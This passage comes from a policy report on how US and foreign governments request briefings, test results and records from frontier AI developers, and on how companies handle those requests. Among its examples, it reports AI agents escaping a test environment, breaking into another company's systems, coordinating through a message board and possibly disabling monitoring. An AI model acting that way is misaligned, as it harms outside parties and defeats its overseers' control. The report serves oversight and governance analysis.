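# Coordinating Government Requests for Briefings from Frontier AI Developers

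## What governments want to know and who does the asking

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Developers know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as what an unreleased model can do, how it behaved in tests, and what the company's own staff use it for. Many government offices want this information, and most of them go to the companies separately. Some ask for a briefing, which is a meeting or call in which the company tells officials things it has not published. Others send letters, sign testing agreements or issue legal demands. Any such approach, from an email to a subpoena, is an information request. Coordinating these requests means deciding which office asks, in what form, and who else in government receives the answer.

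*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls AI risk "a public problem in private hands". Government laboratories led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of defence research, but private companies have dominated modern AI. The study gives three reasons why officials need to know what is happening inside these companies. First, commercial incentives do not reward a company for guarding against harm to the country at large. Second, companies cannot judge every danger alone, which is why Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Energy Department, on the nuclear risks of its models. Third, the armed forces cannot quickly adopt capabilities they do not know about.

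Officials also want to hear about a new AI capability early, because many of the useful responses take time. Many of these have little to do with AI, such as hardening power and water systems, expanding biodefence, deciding where to invest, or amending a law that no longer fits.

### Six kinds of information

What officials ask for falls roughly into six kinds.

- Capabilities of unreleased models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had privately told two US agencies of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.
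- Test results. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Twenty-nine House members then asked for the task prompt, the scoring incentives and the models' reasoning traces, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026).
- Use of models inside the company. An official might ask what share of the changes to a developer's training process a human expert reviews.
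- Security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model. Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine companies how many people have privileged access to them, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).
- Incidents. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of every case in which its agents had escaped containment and engaged in unauthorised activities.
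- Computing plans. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and from owners of very large computing clusters. The reports would have covered plans for the following six months, as Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains.

### Why published documents are not enough

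Companies publish a good deal, but much of it comes out when they release a model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, asked what a regulator would learn under European and American rules about a model that only the company's own staff use. Once a model is released, users report problems and researchers, journalists and competitors examine it. Outsiders can't scrutinize an internal model this way, and they learn of it when the company chooses to tell them.

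The newer laws only partly close this gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that these are summaries, not the underlying test data, and that neither law provides a way to check them. Both laws also tie some duties to "extensive" internal use without defining it. In the European Union, a company must provide a detailed report on a model when it places that model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety processes and reports of serious incidents.

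Some rules allow a regulator to request more, but the regulator must already know what to ask for and whom to ask, and regulators lack that knowledge about internal models. Kwon and Casper worked from legal texts as they stood in January 2026, so their analysis covers what companies must hand over but not what they volunteer, such as the encryption findings, which reached officials through private conversations.

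Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, turned the gap into a list of 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They would start with four:

- Which worrying model behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public ones?
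- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report publicly in general terms and give the sensitive detail to regulators or trusted evaluators, whenever internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. OpenAI, for example, has said publicly that its researchers used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug a training run. Under the proposal, only the private version would include details such as how much autonomy a model has in such work and in which parts of the training process.

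They concede that outsiders would struggle to verify any of this without access to the models. Such access is possible. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator, study their most capable internal models.

Researchers define "internally deployed" differently. Kwon and Casper count a model as internally deployed if only the developer can use it. Charnock and colleagues also include models available to the public, provided the company uses them for privileged work such as AI research. A company could therefore honestly give two officials different lists of its internally deployed models, depending on the definition used.

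### Who asks, and for what purpose

Government testing bodies want access to the model itself and enough technical detail to test it well. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department centre that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both test models by agreement with the developers.

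Security and intelligence agencies want to know what attackers and defenders could do with a model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity within the defence department, heard about the encryption work together with CAISI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services, so it needs to know which weaknesses to warn them about. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy among these agencies.

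Economic departments have their own reasons for approaching developers. The Miami Herald reported that the Treasury wanted access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to look for flaws in its own systems. Anthropic had limited the model to around 40 organisations in April 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), on the NSA's use of Mythos, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff that month to discuss government use of the model and the company's wider plans and security practices.

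Regulators, such as the EU's AI Office, need to know whether a company is complying with the law. Legislators want to hold companies to account and to decide whether the law should change. State attorneys general are gathering material for possible enforcement. After the Hugging Face incident, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes.

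Foreign governments ask too, usually about the effects on their own territory. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that European Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco in May 2026 to learn more about Mythos and request access. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, which he chairs and whose members include finance ministries and central banks. According to Reuters' *Anthropic to brief global watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*, the briefing was to cover weaknesses in the global financial system.

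One model can interest nearly all of these offices at once. In May 2026 a bipartisan group of House members asked ONCD to set up a process for spotting sudden jumps in AI capability. Their letter (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026) listed the participants as CAISI, CISA, the NSA, the Treasury, the intelligence community, the departments of Commerce, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, and "other relevant agencies".

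### Where the questions overlap

The Hugging Face incident shows how requests pile up. The cybersecurity subcommittee's leaders from both parties signed the first request, a short letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Four more followed within six weeks, including a second letter from Casar (2026) after OpenAI replied to the first.

| Date in 2026 | Who asked OpenAI | What they wanted | Deadline |
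|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee | A briefing | None given |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general | Preservation of 11 kinds of records, and a halt to some tests | Immediate |
| 10 August | 29 House members | Public release of the logs, and answers to 23 questions | 24 August |
| 2 September | Rep. Casar | Full answers to the August questions | 15 September |
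| 9 September | Senator Blumenthal | Written answers, including a list of incidents | 24 September |

Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, signed both the request for a briefing and the letter of 10 August.

Three of the requesters wanted to know about other incidents, but each defined them differently. The attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all materials on any earlier intrusion by its models into any computer system, however long ago it happened. The House members wanted to know how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary, with separate figures for training, evaluation and everyday internal use. Blumenthal asked about agents that had escaped containment, and counted "self-coordination" among the unauthorised activities. A model that altered its own permissions without leaving the test environment would fall under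 the House request, but probably not the other two. OpenAI could have used much of the same research for all three requests, but would have had to answer each one separately.

### Briefings compared with access, reports and consultations

Briefings are usually not legally required, and officials can normally ask questions. They are useful because they are fast. Anthropic briefed senior US officials on Mythos before its limited release. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reports that the company held sessions for federal agencies' chief information officers in early May and that its executives briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May. The weakness of briefings is that officials hear the company's account and cannot test it on the spot.

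An agency can be briefed on a model without having access to it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April 2026 CISA could not use Anthropic's Mythos, though an Anthropic official said the company had briefed the agency on what the model could do. The NSA could use it, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA, which infrastructure operators look to for advice on threats, therefore had only a description to work from.

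A written report, such as California's quarterly summaries, gives officials a text to compare with later events, though follow-up questions take longer. A public consultation asks for opinions on a policy, and few companies would use one to reveal what an unreleased model can do. Egan and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy in one consultation that they supported voluntary information sharing. The Bureau of Industry and Security also invited public comment on its proposal on computing plans, published as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

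### Who has to answer

Inside the company, requests go to the policy team, the staff who deal with governments. They gather the facts, mostly from other teams, clear the answer with colleagues and deliver it. To answer the House members' 23 questions, OpenAI's policy team would have needed information from across the company. Researchers would have had to explain what the models' reasoning traces showed. Security staff would have known whether anyone was monitoring the agents, and whether the agents had switched any monitoring off. The members also asked at what level OpenAI had classified these models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own scheme for grading dangerous capabilities, when it had done so and who had decided. Only senior executives could have said whether a pause in training covered every model or just one, and on what basis training had resumed.

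Lawyers are involved in most of these requests. Grassley and Banks asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs and how many of them can access the model weights. Answering requires personnel records and presumably legal advice. Egan and colleagues cite a report that lawyers had warned one frontier developer against working with the government on assessments of chemical, biological, nuclear and similar risks, because of possible liability and regulation. Charnock and colleagues decline to say whether lawyers, technical staff or a dedicated team should run this kind of reporting, since companies differ too much, and they leave the question of how much staff time it takes to future work.

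### How reasonable requests add up badly

Each request to OpenAI seems reasonable. A House subcommittee on cybersecurity should want a briefing on a serious hack, and attorneys general who may sue have good reason to want records preserved. Together, though, the requests are a problem because the same researchers and lawyers may have to go over the same events for each office, with different definitions and deadlines.

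A repeated question can still be worth asking. Casar wrote that by September outside investigations had shown the incident to be far larger than OpenAI's first disclosures suggested, with roughly 1,200 agents coordinating through an improvised message board. A missed meeting is also not always a sign of overload. Anthropic stayed away from a European Parliament session on Mythos on 6 May, the day before the first of its own sessions for federal information officers. According to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*, it cited the "short notice" of the invitation, which may have been the only reason.

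More requests do not reliably leave governments better informed. Anthropic received a letter from the same House members in August, and the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) found both companies' replies inadequate. OpenAI's reply had relied on a conference talk, a blog post and outside reports. The questions still open included whether OpenAI had shared anything about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency, so the members could not tell what other parts of their own government already knew. Five senators had a similar difficulty with the executive branch, and in August they wrote to ask the Trump administration how it was judging the national security risk of new models (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

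## Choosing a briefing, an agreement or a legal demand

An official who needs an answer from a developer can ask in about nine ways. These ways differ in who may use them, whether the company has to reply, how long a reply takes and who may see it. The table lists them roughly from least to most demanding.

| Instrument | Who can use it | What the company must do | Typical speed | Protection of the answer | How it usually fails |
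|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing the company offers | Whoever the company invites | Nothing | Days, when it suits the company | Whatever the two sides agree, within public-records law | The company picks the subject |
| Briefing an office requests | Any office | Nothing | Days to weeks | The same | The company declines or stays general |
| Promise in a safety framework | The authority the company names, if any | Keep its word | When a model reaches a set level | Rarely spelled out | Vague wording |
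| Testing agreement | Chiefly CAISI | What it agreed to | Fast once signed | The agreement's terms | The question falls outside the terms |
| Congressional letter | Any member | Nothing | About two weeks | None | The reply points to published material |
| State reporting law | California, and New York from 2027 | File set reports | 24 hours to three months | Exempt from public-records requests in California | The law does not list the subject |
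| Section 6(b) order | Federal Trade Commission | Answer in writing | Weeks for answers, a year for a report | Trade secrets stay confidential | Too slow, or outside the commission's field |
| Defense Production Act demand | The president, in practice the Commerce Department | Answer | Weeks to months | Confidential if the company asks | Doubt about the legal authority |
| Congressional subpoena | A committee, in practice its majority | Hand over records or testify | Months if the company resists | The committee decides | Partisan control and slow enforcement |

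### Briefings, offered and requested

Companies often offer briefings before anyone asks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to meet the Trump administration and lawmakers in the last week of July 2026 to describe the company's next family of models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global public affairs, said the meetings would partly cover the models' effects on work.

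Kwon and Casper point out that officials don't know what to ask about a model they have never heard of, and an offer like this helps with that problem. But the company chooses the subject, the audience and the date. An official worried about cyberattacks would have had to raise them in a meeting that OpenAI had planned partly to discuss work.

Such meetings also mix information with lobbying. While Altman was preparing the visit, officials were finishing a framework for safety reviews of new models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was due in Washington a week before Altman to promote a plan for an independent regulator. Officials would therefore learn about unreleased models from people with a direct interest in the rules for releasing them. That is a reason to ask for the underlying test results, even if the information is accurate.

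Meetings with chief executives are a poor place for detailed questions. *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* (Gold, 2026) described executives returning to the capital in late September after a weekend of reports that AI agents had got into outside systems without permission. Gold expected most of the executives to be celebrated rather than reprimanded.

An office can also request a briefing itself, as the House cybersecurity subcommittee did after the Hugging Face incident. This suits an official who knows the general subject but can't yet phrase a precise question. The company may decline or send someone who doesn't know the details. It helps to send questions beforehand and to ask for key figures in writing, because two officials on the same call can write down different numbers.

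A request without legal force can still influence a company. In June 2026, Anthropic temporarily disabled two models after the government imposed export controls on them. OpenAI avoided such controls, but Claims Journal reports that it made significant changes at the government's request before releasing GPT-5.6. A company that expects officials to have a say over its next release has a good reason to respond to their requests.

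### Promises and agreements

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which explains how the company will identify and manage catastrophic risks from its models. In some, the company promises to tell governments about certain dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, including how firmly the company commits to sharing information with other companies and governments.

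Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored highest on this criterion, at 90%. Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its ASL-2 standard, a baseline set of security measures and safeguards. G42 promised its more detailed information to the UAE government, which is of little use to U.S. officials. Amazon scored 75% and Google DeepMind 50%. OpenAI scored 10% because it mentioned working with governments but did not specify what it would share. Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less, often because they wrote that they "may" or "aim to" share something.

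The conditions attached to a promise matter as much as its firmness. Google DeepMind aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed a material risk to public safety. The company would judge both conditions itself, so officials would hear nothing about a model that it considered safe. Anthropic's condition is easier to check, but the company first applied the stronger protections in May 2025, so officials learn less from this kind of notice with each later model.

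A separate criterion covered disclosing test results to any audience, including the public. Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64% and Google DeepMind 43%. OpenAI did much better on this criterion than on sharing with governments because it promised to publish information about its tests for major releases. Its framework gives officials some idea of what it will publish on release day, but not of what it might tell the government earlier. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

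Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their actions. OpenAI scored 10%, yet seven months later it was planning to brief the administration and Congress. A company whose models are further from the frontier may also find it easier to score high, because it is less likely to have to carry out an ambitious promise. Companies also revise these documents, and the study found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation, so an official should read the current version before quoting a promise to a company.

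California has given some of these promises legal force. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The fine might also encourage companies to promise less, because a company that says only that it "may" do something is unlikely to violate its framework by not doing it.

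Testing agreements are more specific. CAISI signs them with developers, so it may already have the test result an agency wants.

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). From January, these auditors may know the answers to many official questions. An agency that wants to use their work should ask early whether it may see the findings, because hiring an auditor does not in itself give the government a right to them.

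Egan and colleagues expect voluntary sharing to become less adequate as companies have more to lose from openness. They recommend that the White House's science office and CAISI draw up a plan now for compulsory sharing and testing, to use if the voluntary arrangements fail. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signatories went further. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory independent audits.

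### Letters and subpoenas from Congress

Any member of Congress can write to a company, and the company is free to ignore the letter. Companies rarely do so openly, because the member can publish the letter and complain that it went unanswered.

Two more requests soon joined the five that followed the Hugging Face incident. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation and asked Altman for details of the attack and of other cases of models "going rogue". Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) dates both requests to Thursday 10 September, but Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of the subcommittee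 sent letters on the Wednesday.

Van Hollen's letter shows that an agency with no power to compel an answer can benefit when a senator asks publicly on its behalf. The risk is that the company then gets the same question from both the senator and the agency, worded differently.

Some letters mainly demand action rather than information. TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026) reported that in August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand that they pause AI development or face action in the Senate. The policy team still has to check whether such a letter contains a question and decide who should reply.

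An OpenAI spokesperson responded to Hawley and Van Hollen by telling reporters that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Casar had already objected to an answer that relied on public material. The usual weakness of a letter is that a company can answer politely and on time without adding anything new, and the member can do little except write again.

A committee can go further and issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Its rules determine whether the chair can sign one alone or needs a vote. The company's lawyers then usually negotiate over which documents it will produce and when. If the company refuses outright, the committee can ask the full chamber to hold it in contempt, which can lead to a prosecution or a lawsuit. The whole process can take months.

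A subpoena also gives the company little privacy. Federal freedom-of-information law doesn't cover Congress, so outsiders can't use it to demand the documents, but the committee can publish them itself. The company may ask the committee to keep trade secrets confidential but can't require it to.

The majority party controls the committees and so, in practice, the subpoenas. Casar, a Democrat, was in the minority in 2026, while Hawley led a subcommittee in the majority and was much closer to being able to compel an answer. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats take over Congress in January 2027. They were writing about Nvidia, whose chips allegedly reached China through another company, but the same committees could turn to model developers. A company that gave a thin answer to a minority member in 2026 may get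 the same question from a committee chair in 2027.

### What California and New York require

Under state laws, by contrast, the legislature chooses the questions in advance and every large developer has to answer them. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, it is closer to SB 53, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

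| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Risks from internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Quarterly summary |
| Serious safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

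If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California gives the developer a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it.

These deadlines are short because nobody has to draft a request or negotiate over it. But the state receives only what the law lists. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Seven sets of officials wanted to know about the Hugging Face break-in, yet lawyers could argue either way about whether it qualifies as a critical safety incident.

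A federal official has no right to see these reports, but California may pass incident reports to the federal government, so it's worth asking the state before asking the company. More states may soon hold similar information. Lehane said in July that OpenAI, like Anthropic, supported a Massachusetts proposal on catastrophic risks, and that OpenAI would try to get states to copy one another if Congress did not set a national standard. If states copy the wording exactly, a company could reuse most of one report. Similar laws can still set different reporting deadlines, such as New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days.

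### Federal Trade Commission orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer-protection law. Section 6(b) of its founding statute lets it order companies to answer written questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The commissioners vote on the order, and a company that ignores it can face daily fines. The commission may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

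The commission has used this power on AI companies twice in recent years. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about cloud companies' large investments in AI developers, and gave them 45 days to respond. It also asked what information they had given to any other government body, including foreign ones, in inquiries on the same topics. This question is a simple way for an office to find out who has already asked, but few of the other requests to developers include it.

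In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children. The companies also had to explain how they make money from engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations.

The orders produce detailed answers, but slowly. FTC staff published their report on the cloud partnerships in January 2025, about a year after the commission sent the orders. The subject must also fit the commission's work, as companion chatbots and cloud investments clearly do. A model's ability to attack a power grid would be hard to fit.

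### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the government have its orders filled before others, Title III provides loans and purchases to expand production, and Title VII contains general provisions. According to The Conference Board, these include the power to direct industrial base assessments, which are studies of what American industry can make.

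Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. A person who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term might deter an executive from refusing. If the company asks for confidentiality, officials may not publish the information unless the president decides that national defence requires it.

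Before using Section 705, the government must also define the purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Few of the other instruments require officials to check for existing data.

President Biden applied the Act to AI in October 2023. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful models with possible military or other dangerous uses. Companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

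- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were secured
- the results of safety tests in which experts try to make the model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government had written guidance for such tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and the model's ability to copy itself.

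Until the Commerce Department chose its own thresholds, the order's duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Training compute is easy to measure in advance, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters' location and computing power.

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun to compel these reports. That September the department proposed requiring them every quarter. Critics argued that a law about industrial production was a poor basis for supervising AI safety. No court settled the matter, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and the department never finished its rule. The revocation did not change section 705, so a later president could use it again with a new order.

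Section 705 lapses if Congress doesn't renew the Act, which it has only ever passed for limited periods. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions that do not expire, and section 705 isn't one of them. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. Congress then extended the Act to 30 September 2026. In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend it to 2031, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill.

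The administration has continued to cite the Act since the deadline. On 8 October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. In November, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers, which Newsroom America filed under the Act. Neither announcement proves that the power to demand information survived, because Congress may have provided the refinery money before the deadline and a survey can be conducted under another law. An official should have a lawyer confirm that section 705 is in force before mentioning it to a company.

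Congress may eventually pass a law better suited to AI. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, which they consider the strongest, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, so it won't help anyone who needs answers in 2026 or 2027.

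### The Paperwork Reduction Act

An official who wants to put the same question to several companies also has to think about the Paperwork Reduction Act. Congress passed it to limit the number of forms that federal agencies send out. It covers voluntary questionnaires as well as compulsory ones. For a standard request the process works like this:

1. The agency counts the recipients. The Act applies if it puts identical questions to ten or more persons outside the federal government within 12 months. A company counts as a person.
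2. The agency drafts the questions, estimates how many hours the answers will take and has its own paperwork office review them.
3. It publishes a notice and gives the public 60 days to comment.
4. It sends the revised questions to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies, and publishes a second notice with 30 days for comments.
5. The budget office approves or rejects the request, normally within 60 days of receiving it. An approved form gets a control number that lasts up to three years.

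The two comment periods alone take 90 days, and the whole process commonly takes six to nine months. If the agency skips the process, the government can't penalise a company for refusing to answer. Emergency clearance is much faster and lasts up to six months, but to get it the agency has to show, for example, that waiting would probably cause public harm.

The budget office's regulations also presume that a question addressed to all or a substantial majority of an industry reaches ten or more persons, even if fewer than ten companies receive it. Suppose an agency sends one questionnaire to the six companies that signed the September commitment. If it describes them as the frontier AI industry, the presumption applies because it has asked the whole industry.

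The agency could reply that the presumption fails when an industry plainly has only six members. Or it could define the industry more broadly. Stelling and colleagues found 12 companies with safety frameworks, and six out of 12 is not a substantial majority. Either argument might work, but a cautious agency lawyer may prefer to seek clearance, which would delay the questionnaire until next summer.

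Several kinds of request fall outside the Act. Congress and the states aren't federal agencies, so Grassley and Banks could send the same questions to nine companies, and the Act wouldn't have stopped them from sending them to more. Investigations of a particular company and intelligence activities are exempt, and a question to a single company doesn't normally count. FTC orders under section 6(b) do count, but the commission sent its AI orders to five companies and then seven, both below the Act's threshold of ten. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that proposed the quarterly AI reports, has long held a general clearance for surveys of industry, which can greatly shorten its wait for approval.

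The Act can discourage agencies from coordinating their requests. Five agencies can each email OpenAI a different set of questions tomorrow without clearance, but if they agree on one questionnaire for every leading developer, they may have to wait six months or more for clearance to send it. Although the Act is meant to spare companies repetitive paperwork, it can therefore lead officials to make separate, informal and slightly different requests, which create the most work for a small policy team.

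### One test result in two weeks

Suppose CISA learns that a developer has tested whether an unreleased model can break into a simulated company network. CISA wants to know how often the model succeeded with its safeguards off, and it needs the figure within two weeks to decide whether to warn power companies. It could ask the developer, ask CAISI, or have the Commerce Department issue a demand under section 705.

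Asking the developer takes one email. It should name the model version and the test, and ask for the number of attempts and successes, so that the company can't reasonably reply with a general description. It should also say why CISA needs the figure and who will see it. The Paperwork Reduction Act isn't an obstacle, since only one company is involved. The figure already exists, so the developer's policy team mainly has to find the right researcher and get approval. Two weeks is a realistic deadline, given that House members gave OpenAI the same time to answer 23 questions. The company may still refuse or send a link to something it has published, but CISA would probably know within a few days.

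CAISI might have the answer the same afternoon. But it may have tested an earlier version of the model or used different test conditions, so its success rate could mislead a power company. Its agreement with the developer may also bar it from sharing the result without permission.

The section 705 demand would probably miss the deadline. Lawyers would first have to establish that the power still exists. The Commerce Department would then have to define the inquiry and check whether another agency already has the data, which would mean asking CAISI, one of its own offices. It would then have to draft the demand and give the company a reasonable time to respond. The company could also challenge the demand in court.

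CISA should therefore call CAISI first and email the developer the same day to ask for the figure and for permission for CAISI to share what it has. If neither approach has produced anything after a week, a senior official should call the company. Starting a section 705 demand at that point might help with the next model, but CISA would have to decide on its warning without the number. The demand would mainly add a duty to answer. It wouldn't make the answer much more trustworthy, because knowingly giving a federal agency false information on a matter like this is a crime even when the company answers voluntarily.

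## Handling requests inside a company and estimating their cost

Suppose CISA sends the developer its email about the simulated company network. The question is short, but several people with other work to do may have to help answer it.

Frontier developers don't appear to publish their procedures for handling such requests, so outsiders have to infer them from what officials ask for, what industry groups have told the government, and how companies in regulated industries usually handle inquiries. A careful company would probably take most of the steps described here, though a small policy team might complete several in one phone call.

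### From the inbox to the researcher

The company first has to log the request, but the request may never reach the policy team. A CISA official may have written to a researcher they met at a conference, or asked a salesperson who handles government customers. Sending every contact through the policy team slows down routine technical exchanges between researchers and a testing body such as CAISI, but letting researchers answer freely leaves the company without a complete record of what it has said. One compromise is to let them talk directly under a testing agreement but have them forward anything new. The log should include the exact wording of the request, the deadline and whether the law compels an answer. Subpoenas and demands to preserve records should go to the lawyers the same day.

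Next, the policy team confirms who is asking, because a foreign spy who wants to know how well an unreleased model breaks into networks can easily imitate an official's email address. The team should call the agency on a number it already has and use the same call to ask what else the official needs. CISA probably also has to know when the company plans to release the model, and with what safeguards, to decide on its warning. If the team doesn't ask, it will answer only the literal question and get a follow-up request a week later.

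The team also has to decide how urgent the request is. It is better to put legal deadlines first and then consider what each official will do with the answer, and when. There is some reason to consider seniority, since a White House official may influence the company's next release. But serving the most senior official first can put a senator preparing for a hearing next month ahead of a CISA analyst who needs a number this week.

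Before drafting a reply, the company should check what it has already said. Suppose it told CAISI in the spring that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version has since succeeded in 9 of 20. Both figures are true, but if CISA receives only the newer one and compares it with CAISI's, the company will seem to have contradicted itself. A file of approved answers, each with its date, model version and recipients, prevents most of these inconsistencies.

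The team then has to find whoever can answer the request, which can involve many people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), in its comment on the Commerce Department's proposal for quarterly AI reports, said a company would have to consult the teams that run its computing infrastructure, build its models and test them for dangerous behaviour, the business staff who forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers who support them all.

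Answering CISA's question requires only the researcher who ran the test. The policy team can ask the researcher to write the answer, or interview them for half an hour and write it itself. The interview takes less of the researcher's time, but the researcher should still read the draft, because a policy specialist can easily misdescribe a test. A hurried team may skip the researcher and copy a paragraph from a published document, which gives CISA no new information.

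### From the draft to the record

A good draft starts with the numbers of attempts and successes CISA asked for and then gives the conditions of the test. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but a power company that reads only "30%" couldn't tell how uncertain that figure is.

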